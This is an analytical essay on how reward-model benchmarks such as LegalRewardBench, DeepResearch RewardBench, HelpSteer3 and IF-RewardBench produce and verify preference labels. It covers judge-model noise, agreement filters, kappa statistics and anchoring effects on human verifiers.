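Without a rubric, judge models score long answers poorly. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on research reports written by AI agents that search the web. When a judge scored each report separately, it tended to give 80 or 85 out of 100, so reports of clearly different quality tied or came out in the wrong order. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ordered only 52.5% of pairs correctly when it scored reports separately, but 81.25% when it saw both together. Malik and colleagues also found many ties when they asked judge models for ratings from 1 to 10. A rubric is meant to help by replacing one vague question with several narrow ones.

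In *LegalRewardBench*, people with legal training write a rubric for each prompt from the reference answer, the task's requirements and their knowledge of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro then receives the prompt, the rubric, the reference answer and one response, and returns its reasons and a whole number from 0 to 100. (Whether it is fair to test a reward model without the rubric and the reference answer is a separate problem.)

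One prompt is a question about what a government bureau should do if a company fails to pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The rubric has three criteria. The bureau should send a written demand that states the amount, payment method and deadline. It should add 3% of the fine per day until the added amount equals the original fine, and tell the company about this charge. If the company neither appeals nor pays, the bureau should apply to a court within three months.

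The chosen response gives the 3% rate and the cap but little detail about the demand. The rejected response describes the demand better, including its deadline and payment method, but gives the limit on the daily addition only as "a specified proportion". Both mention the court, and neither mentions the three months. The label depends mostly on the second criterion. The rubric gives no weights, so it doesn't specify how much a missing percentage should count against a fuller description of the demand, and that was left to the judge model. A lawyer would probably agree with the result.

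Explicit weights let readers check how a score was calculated. Liu and colleagues took their scores from two existing evaluations of research reports, using the judge models recommended by the evaluations' makers. One evaluation, ResearcherBench, has weighted criteria written by experts, and the model o3-mini decides whether a report covers each one. The score is the weight of the covered criteria divided by the total weight. One question asks about reinforcement learning for small language models and about distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Its nine criteria have a total weight of 18. The chosen report covers criteria with a total weight of 10, for a score of 55.6 out of 100, and the rejected report covers 6, for a score of 33.3.

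The chosen report leads by 22 percentage points, but its lead depends on two criteria that are nearly the same. One, with weight 3, requires an explanation of why distillation works better than reinforcement learning for small models. The other, with weight 2, requires the report to say that passing on ready-made reasoning patterns by distillation works better than learning new ones by reinforcement. Only the chosen report covers them. Without them, it would have 5 points out of 13 and would rank below the rejected report, which would have 6. The rejected report earns 2 of its points for experimental evidence that reinforcement learning improves small models, which the chosen report lacks.

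The other evaluation, DeepResearch Bench, has Gemini 2.5 Pro write the criteria and weights for each task and score the report alongside a good reference report. If $t$ is the report's weighted score and $r$ the reference report's, the final score is

$$S = \frac{t}{t + r}$$

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 50 on a 100-point scale, and one with twice the reference's weighted score gets 67. Two reports on how wealthy governments invest scored 55.34 and 47.98. If the reference report received the same weighted score both times, the first report's weighted score was about a third higher than the second's, although their final scores differ by about seven points.

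A judge model can also misapply a good criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training grader gave credit and their whole panel refused it. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several requirements and the response met only some. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the response did not state, and in the remaining 29.4%, the response was on the right subject but did not make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions.

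GPT-4o-mini was also too lenient much more often than it was too strict. Compared with the panel's majority on science prompts, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly refused it on 4.4%. This leniency favours responses that mention many topics without saying anything exact. A careless grader too easily passes criteria like the first one in the fine example, which requires three details.

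### Turning scores into pairs

A builder with a score for each response still has to decide which responses to pair. In 2024, Lambert and colleagues chose pairs by the gap between GPT-4's ratings of MT-Bench responses. They paired responses rated 10 with responses rated 1 for an easy subset, 9 with 2 to 5 for a medium subset, and 7 or 8 with 5 or 6 for a hard subset, where the gap could be a single point.

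The two rubric-based benchmarks restrict score gaps in opposite ways. *LegalRewardBench* requires the chosen response to score at least 10% higher than the rejected one, so that a point or two of judge error doesn't decide the label. The chosen response must also rank in the top half of the responses, which prevents a bad response from being chosen just because the other is worse. *DeepResearch RewardBench* sets a maximum gap instead. It discards groups of reports whose highest and lowest scores differ by more than 10 points on DeepResearch Bench or 30 on ResearcherBench, because such comparisons would be too easy. The ResearcherBench limit is looser because each criterion moves the score so much. In the distillation example, a single criterion of weight 2 is worth 11 points.

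A simple model shows the price of each choice. Suppose that two responses have true qualities $a$ and $b$, with a true gap $d = a - b$ greater than zero. The judge model's score for each response is its true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The measured gap then has mean $d$. Variances of independent errors add, so its variance is $2s^2$ and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{2}$. The label is wrong when the measured gap falls below zero, which happens with probability

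$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The percentages below are illustrative, since the values of $s$ are invented. The last column shows what happens if the judge model scores each response four times with fresh errors and the builder takes the average, which halves $s$.

| True gap $d$ | Chance of a wrong label, $s$ = 5 | Chance of a wrong label, $s$ = 2.5 |
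|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 24% | 8% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |

If every pair in a benchmark had a true gap of 3 and nobody corrected the labels, a perfect reward model would score about 66%. A model could score higher only by repeating the judge's mistakes. With a true gap of 20, almost every label would be right, but most reward models might be right as well, in which case the benchmark would not separate them.

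A builder sees only the measured gap, and picking pairs with large measured gaps makes wrong labels somewhat more likely, because those gaps are partly luck and the true gap is usually smaller. If the true gaps between candidate responses have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and $s$ is 5, a pair with a measured gap of exactly 10 has a 12% chance of a wrong label, not 8%.

Assuming independent errors can make the estimated chance of a wrong label too high or too low. If the judge model scores every response to a prompt too low by the same amount, the error cancels out when the builder compares two of them. But if it adds 8 points to the longer response whatever its quality, a better but shorter response with a true lead of 10 has an effective lead of only 2, and the chance of a wrong label rises from 8% to 39%. Averaging repeated scores does not remove this bias, so there is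 good reason to keep the lengths in a pair close, as Liu and colleagues do with a limit of 10%.

They set no minimum gap and instead filter out doubtful labels by checking whether scores agree. DeepResearch Bench gives four sub-scores, for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, and at least three must put the reports in the same order as the overall score. For ResearcherBench, a second judge model, K2-Thinking, must produce the same order as o3-mini. The first filter is weaker than it sounds, because if two reports were equally good and the errors in the four sub-scores were independent and of similar size, more than half of such pairs would pass by chance. The sub-scores also all come from the same judge model, so their errors are probably related, which would let even more pairs pass. The second filter is better because it uses a different model, but mistakes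 that the models share still get through, as they do in the factuality domain of RewardBench 2. The quality of the labels therefore depends heavily on the people who check the pairs afterwards.

### When another judge scores the same responses

Replacing the judge model and rebuilding the pairs directly measures how much the labels depend on the judge. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* for their own benchmark, which is also called LegalRewardBench but is unrelated to the Chinese one. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers answers that rely on the legal documents supplied with the question and, when the documents don't contain the answer, responses that say so.

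Four language models answered 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with six different sets of documents, which gave 2,400 responses. GPT-OSS-120B then sorted the responses into categories instead of giving them numbers. It recorded whether each response attempted an answer or declined and, if it attempted one, whether the documents supported the answer, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. When the documents contained the answer, the better of two responses was the one that did better on the first of these four properties where they differed. When the documents didn't contain the answer, declining was better than answering, and the other three properties were ignored. Franzone and colleagues discarded ties, which left 1,220 of the 3,600 pairs.

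They repeated the labelling with three other judge models. Of the 1,220 pairs, 91.7% kept their direction and only 15 (1.2%) reversed. The other 7% presumably became ties. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the choice of judge hardly matters.

Most of the pairs, however, were easy to label. In 957 of them, one response attempted an answer and the other declined, a difference any competent model can detect, and 99.8% of these pairs (about 955) kept their direction. In the other 263, both responses attempted an answer, so the label depended on the quality of the answer. Since 1,119 pairs kept their direction overall, only about 164 of these 263 did, or 62%. Almost all the reversals are probably in this group too, which would make its reversal rate 5 or 6%.

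The judge models were least reliable on whether the documents supported a response, which decided 169 of the 263 pairs. Two judge models agreed on this 84.3% of the time on average, but Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.379 because 86% of responses received the same top category. For correctness, kappa was 0.771. Using a different judge model would change few labels overall, but many of the labels that require a close reading of the documents.

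## Reference scores from annotators and experts

People can also score the responses without a proposed label to accept or reject. A single annotator may be careless or have unusual tastes, so most projects collect several opinions on each item and combine them by a fixed rule. The rule determines how much of the annotators' disagreement remains in the published labels.

### Seven options and three ratings

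In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected 40,476 comparisons from human annotators. They collected them to train reward models, but the description is detailed enough that a benchmark builder could follow the same steps. Each item is a conversation with two possible final responses from different language models. Three to five annotators compare the responses independently, and each chooses one of seven options. Six are scores from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The seventh is for cases where neither response is valid. Annotators also justify their choice in a sentence or two, and they may search the web but may not use a language model.

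The scale comes from an earlier collection by an overlapping team, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). That team left out the zero so that annotators would look harder for small differences instead of choosing a neutral answer. Even when two responses had received the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, annotators who compared them directly showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

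More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3. They needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. But expertise only helps annotators judge the criteria in the guidelines, and the engineers' criteria included comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the engineers' labels scored 94.0% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, where the correct response also has the richer style, and 52.2% on the Hard ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attention to style also explains the model's poor results on coding tests where only correctness counts.

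To combine the ratings, *HelpSteer2-Preference* first removes any item that an annotator marked as having no valid response. It then keeps the three ratings closest to one another, drops the item if they span more than two points, and otherwise rounds their average to a whole number. The first two examples below come from the paper, and the third is invented.

| Ratings | Three closest | Span | Result |
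|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | Average rounds to 0, so no winner |
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 2, so the second response is better |

In the last row, the rule discards the −3. That is sensible if the annotator misread the task, but if they were the only one to notice a serious error in the second response, the rule has removed the best rating of the four.

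The strength of a preference may also depend on which company manages the annotators. One company supplied annotators for general, science and code items, and their combined ratings cluster around −2 and 2. Another supplied annotators for the other languages, and their combined ratings cluster around zero. The second company's annotators may have learned to rate more cautiously, although easier prompts could also explain the difference.

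### What filtering does to kappa

The finished HelpSteer3 collection has a weighted kappa of 0.890. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so −3 against 3 counts much more than −1 against 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering of outliers and disputed items.

In the earlier collection, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, filtering raised weighted kappa without any annotator changing a rating. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after the researchers kept the three closest ratings per item and dropped the 10% of items with too wide a span, and 0.878 after they also removed items that averaged to zero.

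Even random ratings would show high agreement after such a filter. Suppose that three annotators each pick one of the six ratings by rolling a die. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 have a span of two or less. Among those, the average squared difference between two annotators is 1.47. If the same ratings were paired at random across items, it would be 8.6. Weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of these two averages, or 0.83, which is almost what the real annotators reached at that stage.

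The real annotators did much better than random rating would. Random ratings would have a raw kappa of zero, and the filter would drop 72% of the items, or fewer if it had four or five ratings per item to choose from. The raw kappa and the share of items dropped are therefore much better evidence of the annotators' quality than the final kappa, and a benchmark should report all three.

Clearer guidelines can raise agreement, as can discarding data. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected separate ratings of each response and added two more annotators when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465. The researchers then clarified the guidelines, for example on how to rate helpfulness when a prompt is unclear, which should have made the ratings more consistent. But they also kept only the three closest ratings and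 removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706, and to 0.791 after they dropped the remaining disputed items. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations. The published figures do not separate the effect of clearer instructions from that of selection.

### One constraint at a time

For instruction following, a builder can replace the overall comparison with several narrower questions. *IF-RewardBench* breaks each instruction into a checklist of constraints, about five on average. Two annotators independently judge whether a response meets each constraint. An inspector reviews every response they disagree on, along with about a third of the others, and they discuss the conflicts until they agree. For instructions that came with a checking program, the benchmark uses the program's result instead.

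The benchmark then forms a pair only if one response is at least as good as the other on every constraint and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. If $j_{Ak}$ is 1 when response A meets constraint $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, A beats B when

$$j_{Ak} \ge j_{Bk} \text{ for every } k, \quad \text{and} \quad j_{Ak} > j_{Bk} \text{ for at least one } k$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a kettle that stays under 50 words, addresses the reader as "you" and leaves out the price. Four responses receive these verdicts:

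| Response | Under 50 words | Addresses the reader | Leaves out the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | No | Yes |

A beats the other three, and B beats C because it does equally well on two constraints and better on the third. B and D can't be ordered because B meets more constraints, but D, unlike B, leaves out the price, which a shop owner whose prices change every week might prefer. C and D can't be ordered either, so the four responses give four labelled pairs out of a possible six. Ranking the responses by how many constraints they meet would have put B above D, but it would have implicitly assumed that all constraints matter equally.

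Excluding pairs in which each response meets a constraint the other fails removes a larger share of pairs as the checklist gets longer. If each response meets each constraint 75% of the time and the verdicts are independent, about 17% of pairs conflict in this way with three constraints, 39% with five and 76% with ten. Long instructions therefore lose many of the comparisons in which a reward model has to weigh one failure against another. To test how a model handles these trade-offs, developers need labels from people who have been told which constraint matters more.

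The question is still hard to answer after it is split. The two annotators initially agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. When other people later repeated the procedure, their verdicts matched the final ones closely on constraints the response had met (F1 of 0.923) but less closely on violations (F1 of 0.744). A missed violation can create a false pair. If B and another response both violate a constraint by mentioning the price, and the annotators notice only B's mention, the other response appears to dominate. *IF-RewardBench* therefore has people check the pairs themselves in a later pass. Building the full benchmark of 9,145 pairs cost about $15,000.

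### Votes, rankings and ratings

The 16,038 preference pairs in PPE come from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who receive no training or guidelines. Frick and colleagues chose these votes to avoid the biases of judge models and expert annotators. Voters also know why they asked their questions. But nobody checks whether a voter read both responses, and someone who asks for help with a mathematics problem may not be able to tell which answer is right.

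The 6,120 voters cast fewer than three votes each on average, and each pair has only one vote, so agreement between voters can't be calculated. Like a judge model's errors, differences between voters limit the score that even a perfect reward model can reach. These differences matter less when researchers compare whole language models, because they average out over many pairs. PPE covers 20 models, and each appears in roughly 1,600 pairs, so the random error in a model's win rate is a little over one percentage point. A preference that most voters share, such as one for long answers, would not average out. Frick and colleagues leave ties out of the accuracy score, which removes the pairs that voters found too close to call.

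CheemsBench, a benchmark for Chinese, uses overlapping comparisons instead of single votes. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, collected five responses to each of 2,492 prompts and had different annotators rank them three at a time. Five such tasks cover all ten pairs, and half of the pairs appear in two tasks. A program then combines the rankings and checks for contradictions. If one annotator puts response 2 above response 3 and another puts 3 above 2, the program treats the two as tied. It also treats responses as tied when they form a longer loop, such as 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 3 above 1.

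This method turns most contradictions into missing labels instead of wrong ones, but a single mistake can remove many labels. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and one annotator mistakenly puts 4 above 1, responses 1 to 4 form a loop. The program then ties all four, so six of the ten pairs lose their label. In the finished benchmark, about seven of the ten possible pairs per prompt have a winner.

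There is some evidence that human labelling was worth the effort. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the same benchmark items, and scores based on the human labels better predicted how well reward models picked the best of 32 responses. Human labels also worked better for training. A reward model trained on 3,260 prompts with human labels scored 0.647 overall on CheemsBench, while one trained on 27,861 prompts with unfiltered GPT-4o labels scored 0.549. That comparison favours the first model, because people labelled its training data and the benchmark by the same method. But it also scored higher on the English RewardBench, 0.897 against 0.822, where it had no such advantage.

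*Personalized RewardBench* uses ratings from 1 to 5 only to check its labels, which the researchers set before anyone rated a response. They asked a language model for one response that satisfies a user's stated wishes, labeled chosen, and another that avoids satisfying them, labeled rejected. Five annotators divided the 2,830 pairs among themselves and rated every response for factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit to the user's wishes. For fit, the chosen responses average between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subject areas, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. A gap that large leaves little doubt that the responses differ as intended, but agreement between annotators can't be measured because each pair went to only one of them.

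The same ratings also weaken the benchmark's claim that the two responses differ only in personal fit. For questions on society and culture, the chosen responses average 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. The annotators may have found it hard to call a response helpful when it ignored what the user wanted. Either way, a reward model that knew nothing about the user could have got some of these pairs right by picking the more helpful response.

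### Experts on long agent runs

Labelling takes longer when the response is a sequence of actions. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs of AI agents that used a web browser to shop, post on forums or update records in office software. Six researchers who work on such agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and agents' written reasoning. For each run they answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. If an agent buys the right product along with several unwanted ones, the labels can record both the success and the side effect, which a single score would not separate.

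The benchmarks that supplied the tasks already had programs for judging whether an agent had succeeded. When a program reported a success, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the programs recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, an agent asked to find a listing for a phone may find a valid one that the program's author hadn't anticipated. If a builder had used the programs for labels, reward models would have lost points for correctly recognising the other 44.1% as successes.

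The expert labels are also uncertain. On the one set of runs that a second annotator labelled, the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues settled ambiguous cases by discussion, which gives every run a final label but can hide how doubtful it was. Because experts disagree on roughly one run in ten, a difference of a point or two between judge models means little. The best judge model in their tests was still far below the 89.3% ceiling, as only 69.8% of the runs it called successful were successes according to the experts.

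### What disagreement means

An annotator may disagree with the others because they made a mistake, because they want something different from a response, or because the guidelines don't cover the point in dispute. All three causes produce the same split in the ratings, so a filter based on agreement treats them alike.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, including the HelpSteer2 ratings that the original researchers had filtered out. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref were disputed. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing several causes per pair.

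Response length was the most common factor, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two responses to a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift have 356 and 53 words. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of disputes. When a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for instance, one response describes the database in the first person while the other imitates its command line. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or thought minor, contributed to 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and that treating it as random noise is a mistake.

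The evidence supports this, with some reservations. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each collection, their kappa was just under 0.6, so they often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. Two responses can also differ in length without that difference having decided the vote. But even if taste explains well under the 75% or more of disagreements that the researchers report, it explains too many for them to be dismissed as carelessness.

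The argument for dropping disputed items from a benchmark is that their labels depend on who rated them. If 60% of suitable annotators prefer response A, a panel of three will choose A only 65% of the time, so a new panel would reverse many such labels. A reward model that disagrees with one of them has not clearly made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing disputed items from tests in which a judge model has to pick a winner. In one existing test, they found that judges penalised models for declining an unsafe request or asking about an unclear prompt, on items where people would probably have disagreed about the best response.

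Dropping items that annotators disagree on changes what the benchmark measures. The remaining items are easier and over-represent differences that everyone notices at once. Some of the lost items have a right answer that only one annotator found, and those would be among the most useful for testing a strong reward model. A benchmark without disputed items also can't show whether a reward model is overconfident. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. When they trained a model on every annotator's rating to predict a range of scores, it was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

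If the score is based on picking the better response, there is a stronger case for dropping pairs that divide annotators because of real differences of taste, since neither response is better. Builders could still keep those pairs in a separate set and check that a reward model scores the two responses about equally. Disagreements caused by errors or gaps in the guidelines are different, because more work can resolve them. For example, if two engineers disagree over missing comments in a program, the builder can decide whether comments count, add the rule and have the pair rated again. The written justifications from HelpSteer3's annotators would make such cases easier to find, provided that someone reads them before the filter removes the pair.

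## How people verify labels that a machine proposed

Checking a proposed label usually takes less work than scoring responses from scratch, so many benchmark builders use people's time that way. They then call the benchmark "human-verified", which can mean several different things. People may have read every item, read a sample of the items, or approved the method that produced them. Malik and colleagues did all three within RewardBench 2:

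| Part | Prompts | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A sample of the items on which two judge models had agreed |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Every item, to see whether obeying the constraint had spoiled the response |
| Mathematics | 183 | Every item |
| Safety | 450 | Every item, after GPT-4o had judged the responses against rubrics |
| Focus | 495 | The method only |
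| Ties | 102 | Every item, all of which the researchers had written with help from AI models |

People therefore checked 895 (48%) of the 1,865 items individually. The overall score weights the six parts equally, so a third of it comes from Factuality and Focus, where people did not check the items individually.

Even when people read every item, what they checked varied by task. In mathematics, they checked whether the answer was correct. In instruction following, a program had already checked which response obeyed the constraint, and people checked that this response was still good in other respects. A reviewer looking for bad writing could easily miss an error in the program's result.

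Benchmarks also differ in how they handle a label that a person rejects. For *LegalRewardBench*, one person compared the two responses in each pair, and the researchers kept the pair only if that person and the machine preferred the same response. This agreement filter deletes disputed pairs without correcting them. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a judge model can tell if a response matches a reference answer, corrects rejected labels instead. Llama 3.3 70B proposed a verdict on each response, at least two people also judged the response, and another annotator settled any disagreement between them. An item the machine got wrong could therefore stay in the benchmark with the right label.

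Builders can also have someone label a sample again without seeing the existing labels. This blind re-annotation helps builders estimate how reliable the other labels are, though it does not by itself change the benchmark.

### How much error an agreement filter leaves

Suppose that the machine labels a pair wrongly with probability $e_1$ and that a person working alone would do so with probability $e_2$. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong with probability $e_1e_2$ and both are right with probability $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)$. A pair has only two possible labels, so the person and the machine agree in both of these cases and disagree in all others. The share of wrong labels among the pairs that pass the filter is

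$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{e_1 e_2}{e_1 e_2 + (1-e_1)(1-e_2)}$$

If the machine is wrong on 15% of pairs and the person is independently wrong on 20%, both are wrong on 3% and both are right on 68%. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree leaves 71% of the pairs, and 4.2% of those have a wrong label, much lower than either's own error rate. If a second person with the same error rate also had to agree, only 1.1% of the remaining labels would be wrong, but just 55% of the pairs would remain.

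An error rate of 15% is realistic for a machine. In the finished VerifyBench, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts match the human labels on 83.25% of responses. (Yan and colleagues balanced the benchmark by answer type and correctness, so the model's error rate on the original responses may have been different.)

The formula assumes that the person forms an opinion independently of the machine. Now suppose that the person sees the machine's label and, half of the time, accepts it without checking. A wrong label passes if the person doesn't check it (50%) or checks it and makes a mistake (50% × 20%), which adds up to 60%. A correct label passes 90% of the time by the same reasoning. The filter then keeps 0.15 × 0.6 = 9% of pairs with wrong labels and 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5% with correct ones, so 9/85.5, or 10.5%, of the remaining labels are wrong. Other rates of unchecked acceptance give these results:

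| Labels accepted without checking | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 4.2% |
| A quarter | 78% | 7.7% |
| Half | 86% | 10.5% |
| Three quarters | 93% | 12.9% |
| All | 100% | 15.0% |

The share of pairs kept is also the rate at which verifiers agree with the machine. When verifiers accept labels without checking them carefully, this share rises and the labels get worse. A 93% acceptance rate may therefore mean that the machine is excellent or that the verifiers were inattentive.

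Blind re-annotation can tell these apart in principle, but it needs a large sample. A new annotator who is wrong 20% of the time would agree with 77.5% of the labels in the first row and 73.7% of those in the third. With a sample of 125 pairs, the standard error of each figure is almost four percentage points, about as large as the difference between them. The builder would need around 500 pairs for the difference to be twice the standard error.

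An efficient way to test how carefully verifiers check proposed labels is to reverse some on purpose and count how many they reject. A verifier who checks every label with a 20% error rate would catch 80% of the reversed ones. A verifier with the same error rate who checks only half and accepts the rest would catch 40%. Fifty reversed labels would be enough to reveal a difference of that size. They should come from pairs of ordinary difficulty, since a verifier who is barely reading could still notice an absurd label.

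### Agreement figures in the benchmarks of 2026

Five master's students in law verified the pairs for *LegalRewardBench*, which took 560 hours. Their written instructions were to decide which response was better according to the rubric, and for most tasks the instructions don't mention the machine's verdict. The students could use a language model to help them understand a long prompt, but not to analyse the responses. This is a good design because agreeing with the machine takes at least as much effort as disagreeing.

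In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, the annotators agreed with one another 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% without ties. Agreement between people and the machine was 79.9%, or 86.1% without ties. The implications for the published labels depend on whether the researchers took the sample before or after filtering. The percentages fit a sample of 125 pairs, including 7 ties. Since 5% of the 1,331 published pairs would be only 67, the researchers probably sampled a larger pool before filtering.

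If so, and if all mistakes are independent, the two agreement rates imply that a person mislabels about 12% of pairs and the machine about 11%. The formula then gives an error rate of 1.6% after filtering. If the sample came from the published pairs instead, and a new annotator mislabels 12% of pairs, then 79.2% agreement would mean that about 12% of the published labels are wrong.

The 1.6% estimate is probably too low, because the students and the machine worked from the same rubrics. If a rubric leaves out an exception in the law, both may prefer the same wrong response.

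The procedure was different for the writing tasks, such as drafting an indictment. Their prompts are more than four times as long as the average, and the researchers considered the responses harder to compare, so they also showed the students the judge model's reasons for each score. One would expect less agreement on harder comparisons, but agreement was highest here:

| Tasks | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and machine |
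|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 76.2% | 81.7% |
| Understanding | 70.0% | 73.5% |
| Analysis | 64.7% | 77.7% |
| Decision | 76.2% | 82.4% |
| Writing | 96.2% | 90.0% |

The judge model's reasons may have pointed the students to real differences they would otherwise have missed. They may also have led everyone to the same conclusion, whether or not it was right. Or the writing pairs may have differed more in quality. The samples were small (96.2% fits 25 pairs out of 26, and 64.7% fits 11 out of 17), but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. *LegalRewardBench* could have distinguished between these explanations by hiding the reasons from half the annotators.

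For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, three annotators who had PhDs or were studying for one ranked the research reports independently. Discussing their disagreements raised agreement from 63% to about 85%, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. If those cases are the remaining 15%, discussion settled roughly a quarter of the rankings that were kept.

The 63% agreement is more informative about how hard the task is than agreement reached after discussion, because those rankings were independent. After a discussion, annotators may agree because one pointed out an error the others had missed, or because one was more persistent. The 63% is also better than it looks, since two people ranking at random would produce the same order for half of the groups of two reports, a sixth of the groups of three and a twenty-fourth of the groups of four, or about 32% of all groups in the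 benchmark.

Liu and colleagues also removed cases in which the human assessment "diverged completely" from the machine's. With two reports, that can only mean the person ranked them in the opposite order. But if a person swapped only the second and third of three reports, the case might have been kept, so the published order of the lower-ranked reports may be less reliable than the choice of the best. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the annotators could see the machine's scores.

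That omission matters because Liu and colleagues rely on the human check to answer the objection that their benchmark might favour models similar to the judge models that produced its original labels. They reply that people verified all the labels, that the two main labelling models are not among the 19 models tested, and that dedicated reward models, which have a different design, also keep a consistent ranking across the benchmark's parts.

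The results only partly support this worry. GPT-4.1, which helped score some reports early on, has the highest accuracy on pairs, 91.9%, but identifies the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest average and is closely related to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the labelling models. It may share that model's preferences or just be a good judge.

The verifiers for *IF-RewardBench* saw the earlier verdicts on each constraint, along with their justifications. Those verdicts came from people or checking programs rather than a judge model, but verifiers can defer to colleagues as well as to models. Two people had to accept each pair independently, and 71.2% of the pairs passed. That left 9,145 pairs in the benchmark, so about 3,700 were removed.

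Verifiers removed some pairs for reasons other than a wrong label, so the share of original labels that were wrong may be lower than 29%. Under the guidelines, verifiers had to remove a pair if both responses broke the same constraint and the rejected one broke it less severely. Suppose a prompt sets a limit of 100 words, and the chosen response has 300 words while the rejected one has 105. Both exceed the limit, so the chosen response can win on some other constraint, although a reader might well prefer the rejected one. Verifiers removed other pairs because of differences in style.

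*IF-RewardBench* reports a kappa of 0.67 for verdicts on individual constraints in the first round of annotation and 0.87 in this later check, which it describes as almost perfect agreement. Raw agreement rose only from 92% to 95%. Most of the rise in kappa probably comes from a change in the data. The first-round figures imply about 76% agreement by chance. In the final responses, 74.6% of constraints are met, which puts chance agreement at about 62%. At that level, the first round's 92% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.79. The later check also compared the verifiers' judgments with final verdicts that they had seen in draft and helped correct, so high agreement is unsurprising.

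### How far a displayed label sways people

People tend to stay close to the first answer they are shown, which psychologists call anchoring. Several experiments have measured how strongly a language model's suggestions anchor annotators. None had annotators compare two responses for a reward-model benchmark, but their situation was similar.

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to transcripts with or without a language model's suggestions. Their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time on average without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. Part of the increase could be an improvement, since good suggestions might remind experts of topics they had overlooked. But the 71.5% figure alone would make the model seem much closer to expert judgement than the 43.9% figure does.

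Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 online workers labelling themes in conversations about health and local problems in New York and Boston. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw a list of suggested tags, the same list described as coming from AI, or an answer form with the tags already highlighted. Workers who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels. Treating these labels as the truth also significantly raised the language model's measured performance.

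If the people verifying labels for a reward-model benchmark are swayed by the labels that one judge model proposed, that model and others like it will score higher on the benchmark without being any better at judging responses.

The effect did not show up in the usual signs of careless work. Workers with suggestions were no more likely to fail comprehension questions about the task, and in most conditions they reported more confidence in their answers. They weren't faster either. On the New York conversations, they took 66 to 91 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for workers without suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

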